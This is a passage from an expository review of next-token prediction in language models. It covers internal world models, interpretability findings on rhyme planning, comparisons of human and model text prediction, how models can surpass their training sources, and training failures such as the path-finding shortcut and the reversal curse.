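They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining forces were poor. In a larger experiment, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's force predictions. The program returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of the formulas contained nested cosines of a planet's mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that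 received the true positions, velocities and masses.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the model therefore represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones. The force depends on distance, which is calculated from the coordinates, but even after training a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly (R² = 0.86).

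Liu and colleagues trained new models on the coordinates themselves, for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. With 100 past positions as context, the activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² = 0.998) and the force on the planet less accurately (about 0.9). With only two positions, they encoded the force more accurately (0.999) than the orbit's dimensions.

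A standard approximation shows why two positions favour the force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Given two positions, the model needs only the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, to predict the next one. With many positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Fitting an ellipse gave more accurate predictions, so training did not favour Newton's law. A model can therefore track the orbit without learning the force. But an ellipse is less useful for answering new questions about forces, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to test.

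The positive and negative results can both be right if a model learns whatever description of the situation helps it predict text, but uses that description reliably only in contexts like those in training. To check this in a particular case, researchers need to test several possible descriptions, find which ones affect the predictions, and see in which contexts those stop working. For example, when a model makes wrong turns on a route, researchers can't tell from the errors alone whether it lacks a map or has lost track of its position, but they can find out by intervening on the model.

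### Why features with no immediate use still arise

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to report the whole board. The reported boards were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why models nevertheless learn about squares that don't affect the next move. The loss can shape what a model computes at a given position in three ways:

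- **Direct learning:** the information helps predict the next token.
- **Pre-caching:** later positions can read the activations at this one, so the losses there also reward computing information that will be useful later.
- **Circuit sharing:** the model uses the same parameters at every position, so something it learns because it is useful at one position also appears at others.

Rofin and colleagues measured how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing each contributed while they trained an Othello model. Direct learning had a clear positive effect for squares that affected the legal moves. For the other squares, its effect was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing still had positive effects. As a result, probes could read these other squares, but less accurately than the squares that affected the legal moves. Training can therefore lead a model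 to prepare for later tokens, even though the loss at each position concerns only one token.

Researchers trained small models on children's stories written by GPT-4, with and without pre-caching, which means computing information at one position to help predict later tokens. To remove pre-caching, they stopped the loss at each position from adjusting what the model computes at earlier positions. The loss was 3.29 without pre-caching and 2.53 with it. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both cases, so simple grammar seems to need little preparation for later tokens.

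### Evidence from models trained on human text

The tournament games were the only training data in these experiments that came from people. The evidence from large language models is less complete, because researchers seldom know the exact situation a model should be tracking.

The one test of large models in Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study used puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed. It scored only 0.21 on compression, the study's measure of this consistency. The other models tested, including Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, also had low scores. Because the test measured only answers, it doesn't show whether the models failed to represent the possible arrangements or failed to use them.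 All of these models are now old.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found and could manipulate an internal step that represented Texas, which the question doesn't mention.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model it studied plans rhymes. Before the model starts writing a line of poetry, it identifies words that could end the line, and these candidates influence the words that lead up to the ending. If the previous line ended in "light", for example, candidates such as "night" could affect the first words of the next line. A model that handled only one word at a time would have to find a rhyme when it reached the end.

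Another Anthropic study from 2025 examined how Claude predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited length. The text doesn't state how long the current line is so far, and tokens vary in length, so the model has to count characters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the model represents the count as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions and compares such quantities by rotating the curves. The essay argues from this that a training task doesn't determine what the resulting calculation looks like. The line-break result supports that argument, since predicting a single token depends on a count and a comparison.

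These findings come from a finished assistant, not a base model, but the mechanisms plausibly come from pretraining, since human text contains many poems and fixed-width lines. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the rhyme finding as qualitative and propose much simpler tests that use rhymes and question answering. These should make it easier to compare models, including base models.

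Rofin and colleagues studied Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters pretrained on ordinary text and code. They removed individual features, which are directions in the model's activations that often have a recognisable meaning, and compared how each removal affected the next token and later ones. Features with unusually large or small effects on later tokens were more often about code and other formal text.

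They also tested whether the features that affect later predictions are the ones that let a probe guess tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. The correlation was negative. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the probe succeeds because neighbouring tokens call for similar information, and not because the model plans ahead. That is a good reason not to treat every successful probe for future words as evidence of a plan. But an average over many features in ordinary text could easily miss planning that happens only in special cases such as rhymes, and Gemma 2 may differ from Claude in this respect. (Some planning tasks defeat next-token training altogether, which is a separate problem.)

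Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can also fail to use representations they have built from the text they are given, even when a task requires them. A model that gives a wrong answer about where the key is may therefore still have represented its location.

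## How to test whether a model infers the writer and predicts better than people do

A model may have to work out who is writing as well as what situation the text describes. Because it learns from millions of writers, it might also predict text better than any of them could. To check that, researchers first need to know how well people predict text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this with a game in 1951.

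### Shannon's guessing game

The player sees the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character, which can be a letter or a space. The player keeps guessing until they get it right, then moves on to the next character. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* gives results typical of a good player. In a passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight characters took more than five guesses.

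Shannon also varied how many preceding letters the player knew, using 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The player's first guess was right 36% of the time with two letters, 60% with 14 and 80% with about 100.

The number of guesses a player needs for each letter can be used to calculate upper and lower limits on the entropy of English. Suppose a player needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10% and three for 10%. A second person who always guessed as the first did could reconstruct the passage from those numbers, so they contain as much information as the text. Their entropy is 0.92 bits per letter, and the entropy of the text can't be higher. The lower limit comes from the most predictable text that would produce the same numbers, in which 70% of letters are certain and the rest are an even choice among three. That text has an entropy of 0.48 bits per letter. From the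 real guesses, Shannon calculated limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter with about 100 letters of context. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits.

Shannon concluded that anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without being aware of it. But *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that his only player was his wife, who could also consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. Ren and colleagues repeated the game online with 683 people and sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. With about 100 characters of context, the first guess was again right nearly 80% of the time. They estimated an entropy of 1.22 bits per character for unlimited context, and found that a reliable estimate may take about 1,000 predictions at each context length, ten times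 as many as Shannon had.

As Wagner and Abend point out, players of the game give their best guess, whereas a language model estimates probabilities. A player who guesses "e" first needn't know whether its probability is 40% or 90%, but a model outputs every probability. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the loss per character of four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the models' loss was within Shannon's limits with 100 characters of context and kept falling up to about 10,000. But Shannon's player predicted a biography in 27 symbols, and the web pages had capitals and punctuation, so these figures don't show whether the models would have beaten that player.

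### People against small language models

Two studies from 2022 gave people and models the same text. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues had 50 people guess each of the 5,113 words in a podcast transcript. The average person was right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the".

GPT-2 predicted 36% of the words correctly, and the most common guess among the 50 people was right on 37%, going by the shares that Goldstein and colleagues report. GPT-2 was therefore better than a typical person and about as good as a vote among the 50. The people had read the earlier words but could see only the last ten at a time, while GPT-2 can read up to 1,024 tokens.

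*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on the kind of web text that models learn from. In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token, seeing the right answer after each one. They were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, was right 56% of the time, and even GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven participants guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

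Part of the gap probably exists because people aren't used to guessing fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They caution that this filter may also have removed rare names, which models predict better than people do.

### Getting probabilities from people

Models learn to assign a probability to every possible next token, not just to guess the likeliest one, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Even when Ren and colleagues tried a version of Shannon's game in which players bet on each of only 27 possible characters, most players gave up.

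Shlegeris and colleagues asked for comparisons instead. Suppose someone thinks that "milk" is twice as likely as "sugar" after "She takes her coffee with", and six times as likely as "cream". If no other word is possible, their probability for "milk" must be 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or 0.6. Covering a full vocabulary this way would take about 50,000 comparisons per context, so they drew a few alternatives from a small GPT-2 model. They gave more weight to answers about tokens that GPT-2 seldom produces, to make up for the rarity of those tokens in the sample.

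Each of the 54 participants saw an opening and two tokens, the real next one and one from GPT-2, and chose one of 11 probabilities between 1% and 99% to show how likely each token was to be the real one. A participant who believed that GPT-2 writes exactly like people should always answer 50%, even if they thought one token was a much more likely continuation than the other. The scoring rule corrected for this by giving participants the best expected score when they reported their own relative probabilities for the two tokens. Some participants found the rule hard to understand.

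People's estimated perplexity was well above that of the GPT-2 models tested. The method tends to underestimate perplexity because it uses only about ten alternatives per context, but people who express their probabilities badly score worse than their knowledge warrants. The calculation also assumes that all participants share one distribution. Shlegeris and colleagues reasonably conclude that human perplexity is high but that they can't measure it precisely. The accuracy results are stronger evidence that people predict worse than language models, because they don't have these problems.

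GPT-2 predicts text better than people do, even though it writes much less coherent text. A predictor has to weigh all the possible continuations, including choices between near-synonyms that make no difference to a reader, while a writer needs only one good continuation.

Models also have the advantage of memory. They retain more facts than people do and, as Oh and Linzen note, keep an exact record of the text so far. When a passage repeats, models can give its words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them much less well. People lose track even within a sentence and may accept "The keys on the table is rusty", a mistake that models make less often.

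### Predicting the results of experiments

Newer comparisons test specialist knowledge instead of the prediction of single words. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) paired 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers with copies whose findings had been changed, for example by reversing an effect. Neuroscientists had to pick the real version of each summary. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, so the test used next-token probabilities directly.

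The 15 models averaged 81% accuracy and the 171 neuroscientists 63%. Answers from those who rated themselves most expert on the topic were right 66% of the time. Base models did slightly better than their chat versions, which suggests the ability came from pretraining.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the papers, and papers from early 2023 were no easier than later ones. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered findings, so they were using the background and methods too, not only noticing something unnatural in those sentences. The difficulty of items correlated at 0.75 between models, but at only 0.15 between models and neuroscientists. A follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025), used 100 items altered by GPT-4 because the models' lead over people was smaller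 on them, and the models were still clearly ahead.

No one seems to have repeated the token-guessing contest with a current base model. Such a model would almost certainly win, since one with 125 million parameters beat every player in 2022.

### Does learning from people limit a model to their abilities?

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can write "3,233 = 53 × 61" by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a model given only "3,233 =" must find the factors to predict the rest, which is impractical for very large numbers. This is the usual reply to the common argument that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

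Ordinary text has milder versions of the same problem. Scientists copy results from an experiment into a paper, but a model has to predict them. A columnist may spend a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of calculation per token. People can make mistakes without knowing why, but a good predictor has to know which mistakes a particular writer tends to make. The loss therefore continues to reward better prediction after a model becomes as capable as the writer.

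Critics of this reply accept that human ability doesn't limit how well a model can predict text, but they doubt that the difficulty of the task reveals much about what a model learns. They argue that because every model has limited capacity and rare text barely affects the average loss, training does little to make a model learn factoring. A model that completes a list of products and factors with numbers of the right length has already learned most of what is worth learning from such lists.

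They also object to the claim that predicting text is harder than being a person. People's brains predict what they will see and hear, and that task has no upper limit either. Comparing the tasks in the abstract ignores that people and models predict different things and have different resources for doing so.

Both points are sound, and they don't conflict with the original reply if its purpose is only to show that imitation doesn't limit a model to human ability. Experiments are needed to find out how far training actually gets.

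### Inferring who is writing

A predictor also has to work out who the writer is, which the writer already knows. Researchers can test this directly by giving a model anonymous posts from people whose age or home town they know and asking it to guess these details. They need to remove posts that state the answer and any text the model may have memorised, and to compare the model's score with the score from always guessing the most common answer. Isolated reports of a model naming the author of a passage are only anecdotes, because they don't record how often it names the wrong person.

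Even a good score wouldn't show that the model uses the trait when it predicts text. To test that, researchers could state the trait at the start of a document and measure how much the loss falls. In the earlier example of "lift" and "elevator", stating the writer's nationality would help a model much less if it had already inferred the nationality from the spelling of "colour".

Chess offers a similar comparison, with moves in place of words. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a model trained on the moves of many players, then trained further as 14 separate versions, each on the games of one famous player. On new games, the share of moves predicted correctly rose for 13 of the 14 versions, with changes ranging from −0.5 to +3.2 percentage points. Knowing the player helped only a little, perhaps because strong players often choose the same move, or because the general model could already infer something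 about the player from the opening moves. Writers have more freedom than chess players, so identifying them could improve predictions more.

In Scheibner and colleagues' study, the models' predictions kept improving over thousands of characters, as they would if the models were gradually learning about the writer. The researchers consider the explanation that a hidden property of the whole text affects every word, and the model estimates it more precisely as it reads. But that property could just as well be the subject or the type of document. They calculate that this explanation would also require text to be almost predictable once the property is known, with less than half a bit of entropy per character. They see the steady improvement as evidence that distant parts of a text also depend on each other directly. In long contexts, a growing share of tokens became almost certain, which fits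 repeated names and phrases better than clues about the writer.

These results leave open how much base models infer about individual writers.

### Beating every player in the training data

A model may outperform the people it learned from without identifying any of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with chess models of 50 million parameters, trained to predict the characters in records of online games. The models were never given a board or the rules. One learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, and the other two had limits of 1300 and 1500.

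Zhang and colleagues estimated the models' ratings from 300 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, set to three levels of strength. At a temperature near zero, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

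This happens because players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each with a probability of 10%. A model that has learned these frequencies and samples from them also finds the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the most likely move instead, it finds the best one every time. This has the same effect as a majority vote among the players. In the podcast experiment, a vote among 50 people likewise raised the share of correct words from 28% to 37%.

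Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature is necessary for the model to surpass the best player if every player is equally likely to have produced the game so far. Without this, the model's moves are a plain average of the players' moves, which can't be better than the best player's. In their experiment, the models surpassed their players only at low temperatures. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30% as the temperature fell from 1 to almost zero. Its estimated chance of winning rose by 2 percentage points per move on average. Much of that gain came from a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced its chance of winning.

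A vote helps only if the best move is also the most common one. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a model that plays the likeliest move always makes it too. Likewise, a model that gives the likeliest answer repeats misconceptions that most writers share.

The model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less varied, and the stronger group's moves did have lower entropy in common positions. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than carelessness. This explanation is plausible, but the other two models also stopped at about 1500, so the limit may lie in what such a small model can do without seeing the board. The main model in *CHSM8*, which also learned from moves, beat the 1500 model by the equivalent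 of 363 rating points. This shows that training on moves can produce a stronger player, but it doesn't explain the limit, because the two models differed in design as well as in training games.

### Combining what different people know

Voting is one of several ways a model can outperform its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional facts, created artificial experts, each with knowledge of some of the facts, and trained GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts generated.

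When the experts' errors were independent, voting worked even better than in chess. Each of 100 experts had the right answer for only 20% of the facts. The model got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0, and did about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

Real people often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know, so their errors aren't independent. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose lawyers write 90% of the text about law and are right 95% of the time, while cryptographers write the other 10% and are right 30% of the time. For text about cryptography, the roles are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of questions about both subjects, either group gets 62.5%, while a model that matches the text gets 88.5% without a change in temperature. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, because here the likely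 writer depends on the subject. In the experiments, the model also became accurate when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own fields.

Neither method produces an answer that no expert knew. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. Abreu and colleagues therefore also tested questions that require facts from two experts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, a model that has learned both facts might name the founder's birthplace, though neither expert could. According to Abreu and colleagues, this too depends on a varied enough group of experts. The model must also have learned the facts in a form it can combine, instead of storing each answer separately.

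## What next-token prediction teaches badly or not at all

Next-token training can produce a model that predicts text better than people do, yet it fails to teach some tasks that a short program could solve. The cause can be the objective (which predictions the model is trained to make, and from what input), the data, or the architecture (how the model computes and stores what it learns).

### Errors in writing and errors in training

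A common criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, it has an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that this criticism assumes the model predicts well as long as the text so far is correct. Such a model has learned its task, and a program that checked the model's output and went back after each mistake could still get good answers.

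"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" argues that training itself can fail. During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. If those tokens reveal the rest of an answer, the model can learn to finish a partly given answer without learning to find one itself. A program that checks answers is then much less useful, because it can only choose among the model's guesses.

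### A path with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan's test uses star-shaped networks, in which several arms lead away from a starting point and never branch again. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the start and the end of one arm, and has to write out the points along that arm. Suppose the arms are 7→3→9→5 and 7→2→8→4, and the model sees:

8→4, 7→3, 3→9, 7→2, 9→5, 2→8; start 7, goal 4.

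The correct answer is 7, 2, 8, 4. After the start, the model has three points to predict:

| Point to predict | True answer so far | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | Trace the links back from the goal: 4, 8, 2 |
| 8 | 7, 2 | Look up the link from 2 |
| 4 | 7, 2, 8 | Look up the link from 8, or copy the goal |

Only the 2 requires the model to look ahead. Each of the other points needs a single lookup, which a transformer can learn quickly with circuits like induction heads. Once it has, those points add almost nothing to the loss, so they no longer train the model to trace a whole arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

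The model then has to learn to trace the arm from the first choice alone. If it gets one step of the tracing right and another wrong, it still picks the right arm no more often than chance, so partial progress doesn't lower its loss. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations may work.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples until they answered all of them correctly. On new networks of the same shape, the models picked the right arm about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five, as they would by guessing. They had learned only the lookup, because when the researchers supplied a random first point, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong one.

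The failure affected transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The loss function doesn't favour the wrong solution, so the failure doesn't contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem. The correct arm is certain, so the entropy is zero, and a model that guesses between two arms has an avoidable loss of 0.69 nats at the first step. The objective is at fault in a narrower sense, because supplying the true earlier tokens removes most of the training signal that would lead the model to the solution.

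Two changes to the training support this explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan had models write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, so that every step was a lookup. This greatly improved learning, even for models without pretraining. They also replaced the answer so far with meaningless placeholder tokens, which made the shortcut impossible. Most models then couldn't fit the training examples, but on some of the easier networks, models learned to find the path.

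### Easier examples and rearranged text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same failure affects richer tasks such as writing stories. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The novelist had to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model might learn only to predict the resolution from what came before.

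Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the path-finding result is strong evidence about planning in general. The original task remained unlearnable with only nine points and as many as 100 million fresh examples, but small changes made it learnable on small networks. These included asking for the path to a random point on the arm instead of always the end, varying the length of the arms, and hiding some of the earlier tokens. Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they include easier versions of the same problem, since a model that can trace one link back has part of what it needs to trace two.

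By this account, the data causes much of the failure. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so the failure may be less common there. But none of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the networks grew. The architecture also contributes, because in a transformer that reads from left to right, the activations at an early link can't use links that come later in the list. Small networks became learnable when Frydenlund listed each arm's links in order, even though they were still mixed with links from other arms.

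Developers can also rearrange the training text. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later part of each path and inserted it, between special markers, before the first choice. In the example, the model would see 8 before it had to predict 2. They trained on a mixture of original and altered examples, barely changing the loss and leaving the architecture as it was. On networks with 20 short arms, accuracy rose from 5% to 100%, even when the model wrote its answers in the ordinary way. On networks with two longer arms, accuracy stayed near 50% when the model answered in the ordinary way, but rose to 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate goal. On the largest problems from a test of algorithmic reasoning, accuracy rose from 27% to 48%.

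A model trained in the ordinary way can also find paths in a network it has memorised. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the individual links of one fixed star-shaped network with up to 50,000 points, and on the first steps of three quarters of its paths. The models then predicted the first steps of the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy. They had learned similar representations for points on the same arm of the star, so they could find the first point by its resemblance to the goal instead of tracing every link. The 2024 failure therefore applies to networks that first appear in the model's context. It is an open question whether facts learned from ordinary text form equally useful patterns, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe earlier results on reasoning in natural language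 as mixed.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the objective so that, at each position, the model has to predict the next token and one or more tokens after it. In the example, it must predict both 2 and 8 after seeing only 7, so it can't find 8 by looking up the link from 2. The model needs the extra predictions only during training and can then write one token at a time as usual.

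Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that training a model to predict one additional token was enough for it to solve networks with two arms of five points. They explain why for paths with only three points (start, middle and goal). On these paths, the token after next is the goal, which the model can copy from the question. Learning to copy it trains the first layer to pick out the goal, and the second layer can then find the point that links to it. In ordinary training, the two layers must learn their parts together from a much less useful signal.

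Blocking the shortcut explains only part of the advantage of predicting several tokens. Huang and colleagues also tested models on networks that branch at every step, where looking up a link doesn't reveal the next point. Ordinary models improved with more data, but models that predicted several tokens still did better in most settings.

The benefits of multi-token prediction are less consistent on natural text and code. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. The smallest did worse with multi-token prediction, while the largest solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another. For models with 7 billion parameters trained on ordinary text, predicting two tokens at once made no difference to multiple-choice scores, and predicting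 four lowered them. An early advantage on school mathematics disappeared with more training.

In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) tested several versions at about 1.5 billion parameters. The table includes their results for a simple version that predicts four tokens. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in 3-SAT it finds true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

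| Study | Test | Next token only | Several tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Star with two arms | 50% | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues | 3-SAT | 10% | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues | Countdown | 60% | 65% |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | Countdown | 46% | 56% |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Programming, 7 billion parameters | 30% | 34% |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | 22 general language tests | 40.4% | 39.9% |

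The drop on the general tests is small enough to be due to chance, but another version, modelled on DeepSeek's, scored only 35.8%. Predicting distant words exactly may use capacity that a small model needs to predict the next word. Czinczoll and colleagues' own method instead has the model predict its later activations, so it can anticipate what is coming without predicting exact words. This kept the general score at 40.3% and raised the Countdown score to as much as 57%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also has a model predict its own later activations, and reports close to 100% accuracy on star networks.

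It is less clear how much a lack of foresight harms ordinary text. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) finds that models trained only to predict the next token already hold a lot of information about later ones, and that light additional training makes it usable. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that models hold less of this information about tokens further ahead. In three models writing ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The findings are compatible, since a model can anticipate the end of a phrase without planning the paragraph.

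### Learning a fact in one direction

In the path-finding task, whether the model succeeds depends on the order in which it writes its answer. The order of a sentence similarly affects how models learn facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 and Llama models further on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models then couldn't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

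Larger models and rephrased training examples didn't solve the problem, which also appeared with real people. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could answer that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The training objective helps explain this. In the sentence about Hawthorne, the model learns to predict the title from the name, but never has to predict the name from the title. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained on one direction does not favor the correct answer over wrong ones in the other direction. The data matters too, because a corpus often states famous facts in both directions but may mention an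 obscure one only once. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem therefore persists even with trillions of training tokens.

One remedy is to train on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. With the same computing power as ordinary training, this gave far better results on reversed questions. Changing the training objective can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one test for GLM, a model that learned to fill in gaps in text, compared with 0% for Llama.

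The problem remained in 2026. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Its training included some facts in both directions, to teach it that such statements can be reversed. With next-token prediction, its accuracy at reversing facts seen in only one direction was still near zero. They then preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so that the model had to work out the missing words. This raised accuracy to 45% on facts about invented celebrities. BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, reached 86% after learning to fill in hidden words.

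These methods worked only if the name was sometimes among the hidden words; otherwise, accuracy fell to zero. The models' activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, which suggests that each model had stored two separate facts instead of linking them. Changing the objective or the data can therefore fix the answers, but the failure to connect the two directions seems to come from how these models learn and store facts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise had to include both directions of every link for their models to find paths in large memorised networks.

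Models use facts in their context much more flexibly than facts stored in their parameters. An assistant that can look up a document about Hawthorne may therefore answer either question, regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

### The thoughts that writers leave out

Documents usually record the result of someone's thinking and leave out most of the thinking. For example, a mathematician publishes a proof without the failed attempts. As Thankaraj and colleagues observe, people usually know their goal before they choose their words, but a model has to predict the words from the earlier text alone.

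If a hidden thought led to the text, the model has to average over possible thoughts, just as it averages over possible writers. The training data omits these thoughts, and the architecture separately limits the model to a fixed amount of computation per token. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that models can learn some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks by next-token prediction if the training text spells out each step before the answer.

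One way to supply the missing steps is to have a model write plausible thoughts for existing documents, then train on the thoughts and documents together. Another is to reward useful thoughts during pretraining. Suppose a textbook contains "17 × 24 = 408" without the working. A model gives "408" a probability of 0.05 if it answers at once, and 0.8 if it first writes "340 + 68". The reward can be the increase in log probability, which is log(0.8/0.05), or 2.8 nats. An irrelevant thought gets no reward. This method takes a lot of compute, however, since the model may write dozens of tokens to predict one. A thought that helps predict the text may also differ from the author's.

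A model can also do the additional calculation in its activations instead of in words. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model pause at selected positions and feed its activations back into itself for several steps before choosing a token. They trained the model to predict the next several tokens of the true text from the results of these steps. On mazes, Sudoku and a set of logic problems, the method substantially outperformed ordinary training.

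The thoughts also have to break the problem into learnable steps. Frydenlund trained models to write out which first point belonged to which end point before giving the path. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, because matching even one pair already required tracing a whole arm.

### Learning that continues for years

A more general argument is that imitating text can't teach a system to keep learning over long periods. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict the moves of a game-playing program as the program improves over a million rounds of practice, then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play. It may copy a beginner or an expert convincingly, but to keep improving as the program did, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million parameter updates using only its activations.

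An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find and run the learning program it was imitating. A transformer can represent only what its fixed calculation can do, and it is very unlikely to contain a working copy of an entirely different large-scale learning method. By the same reasoning, a language model might imitate someone who has just finished a month of mathematics lessons, but not how that person would develop a new field over twenty years. If this is right, more text of the same kind won't solve the problem, because it comes from combining imitation with an architecture whose parameters no longer change.

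One reply is that models can already learn new facts and patterns from their context, and in theory a transformer's calculation can imitate a few steps of parameter updates. A database of notes can add to this. These points are compatible with the argument, which depends on the difference between storing information and acquiring new ways of thinking. Nobody would expect a 15-year-old with excellent notes to do the work of someone with twenty years of experience. It is hard to say in advance how far this comparison holds for a model that has already learned from most published fields.

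A stronger reply is that the parameters can be updated. Many copies of a model could work on problems for a week, and developers could train the next model on the results. Human knowledge also grows largely because each generation teaches the next. Critics expect mistakes to accumulate, because a model that trains on its own wrong conclusions becomes more confident in them.

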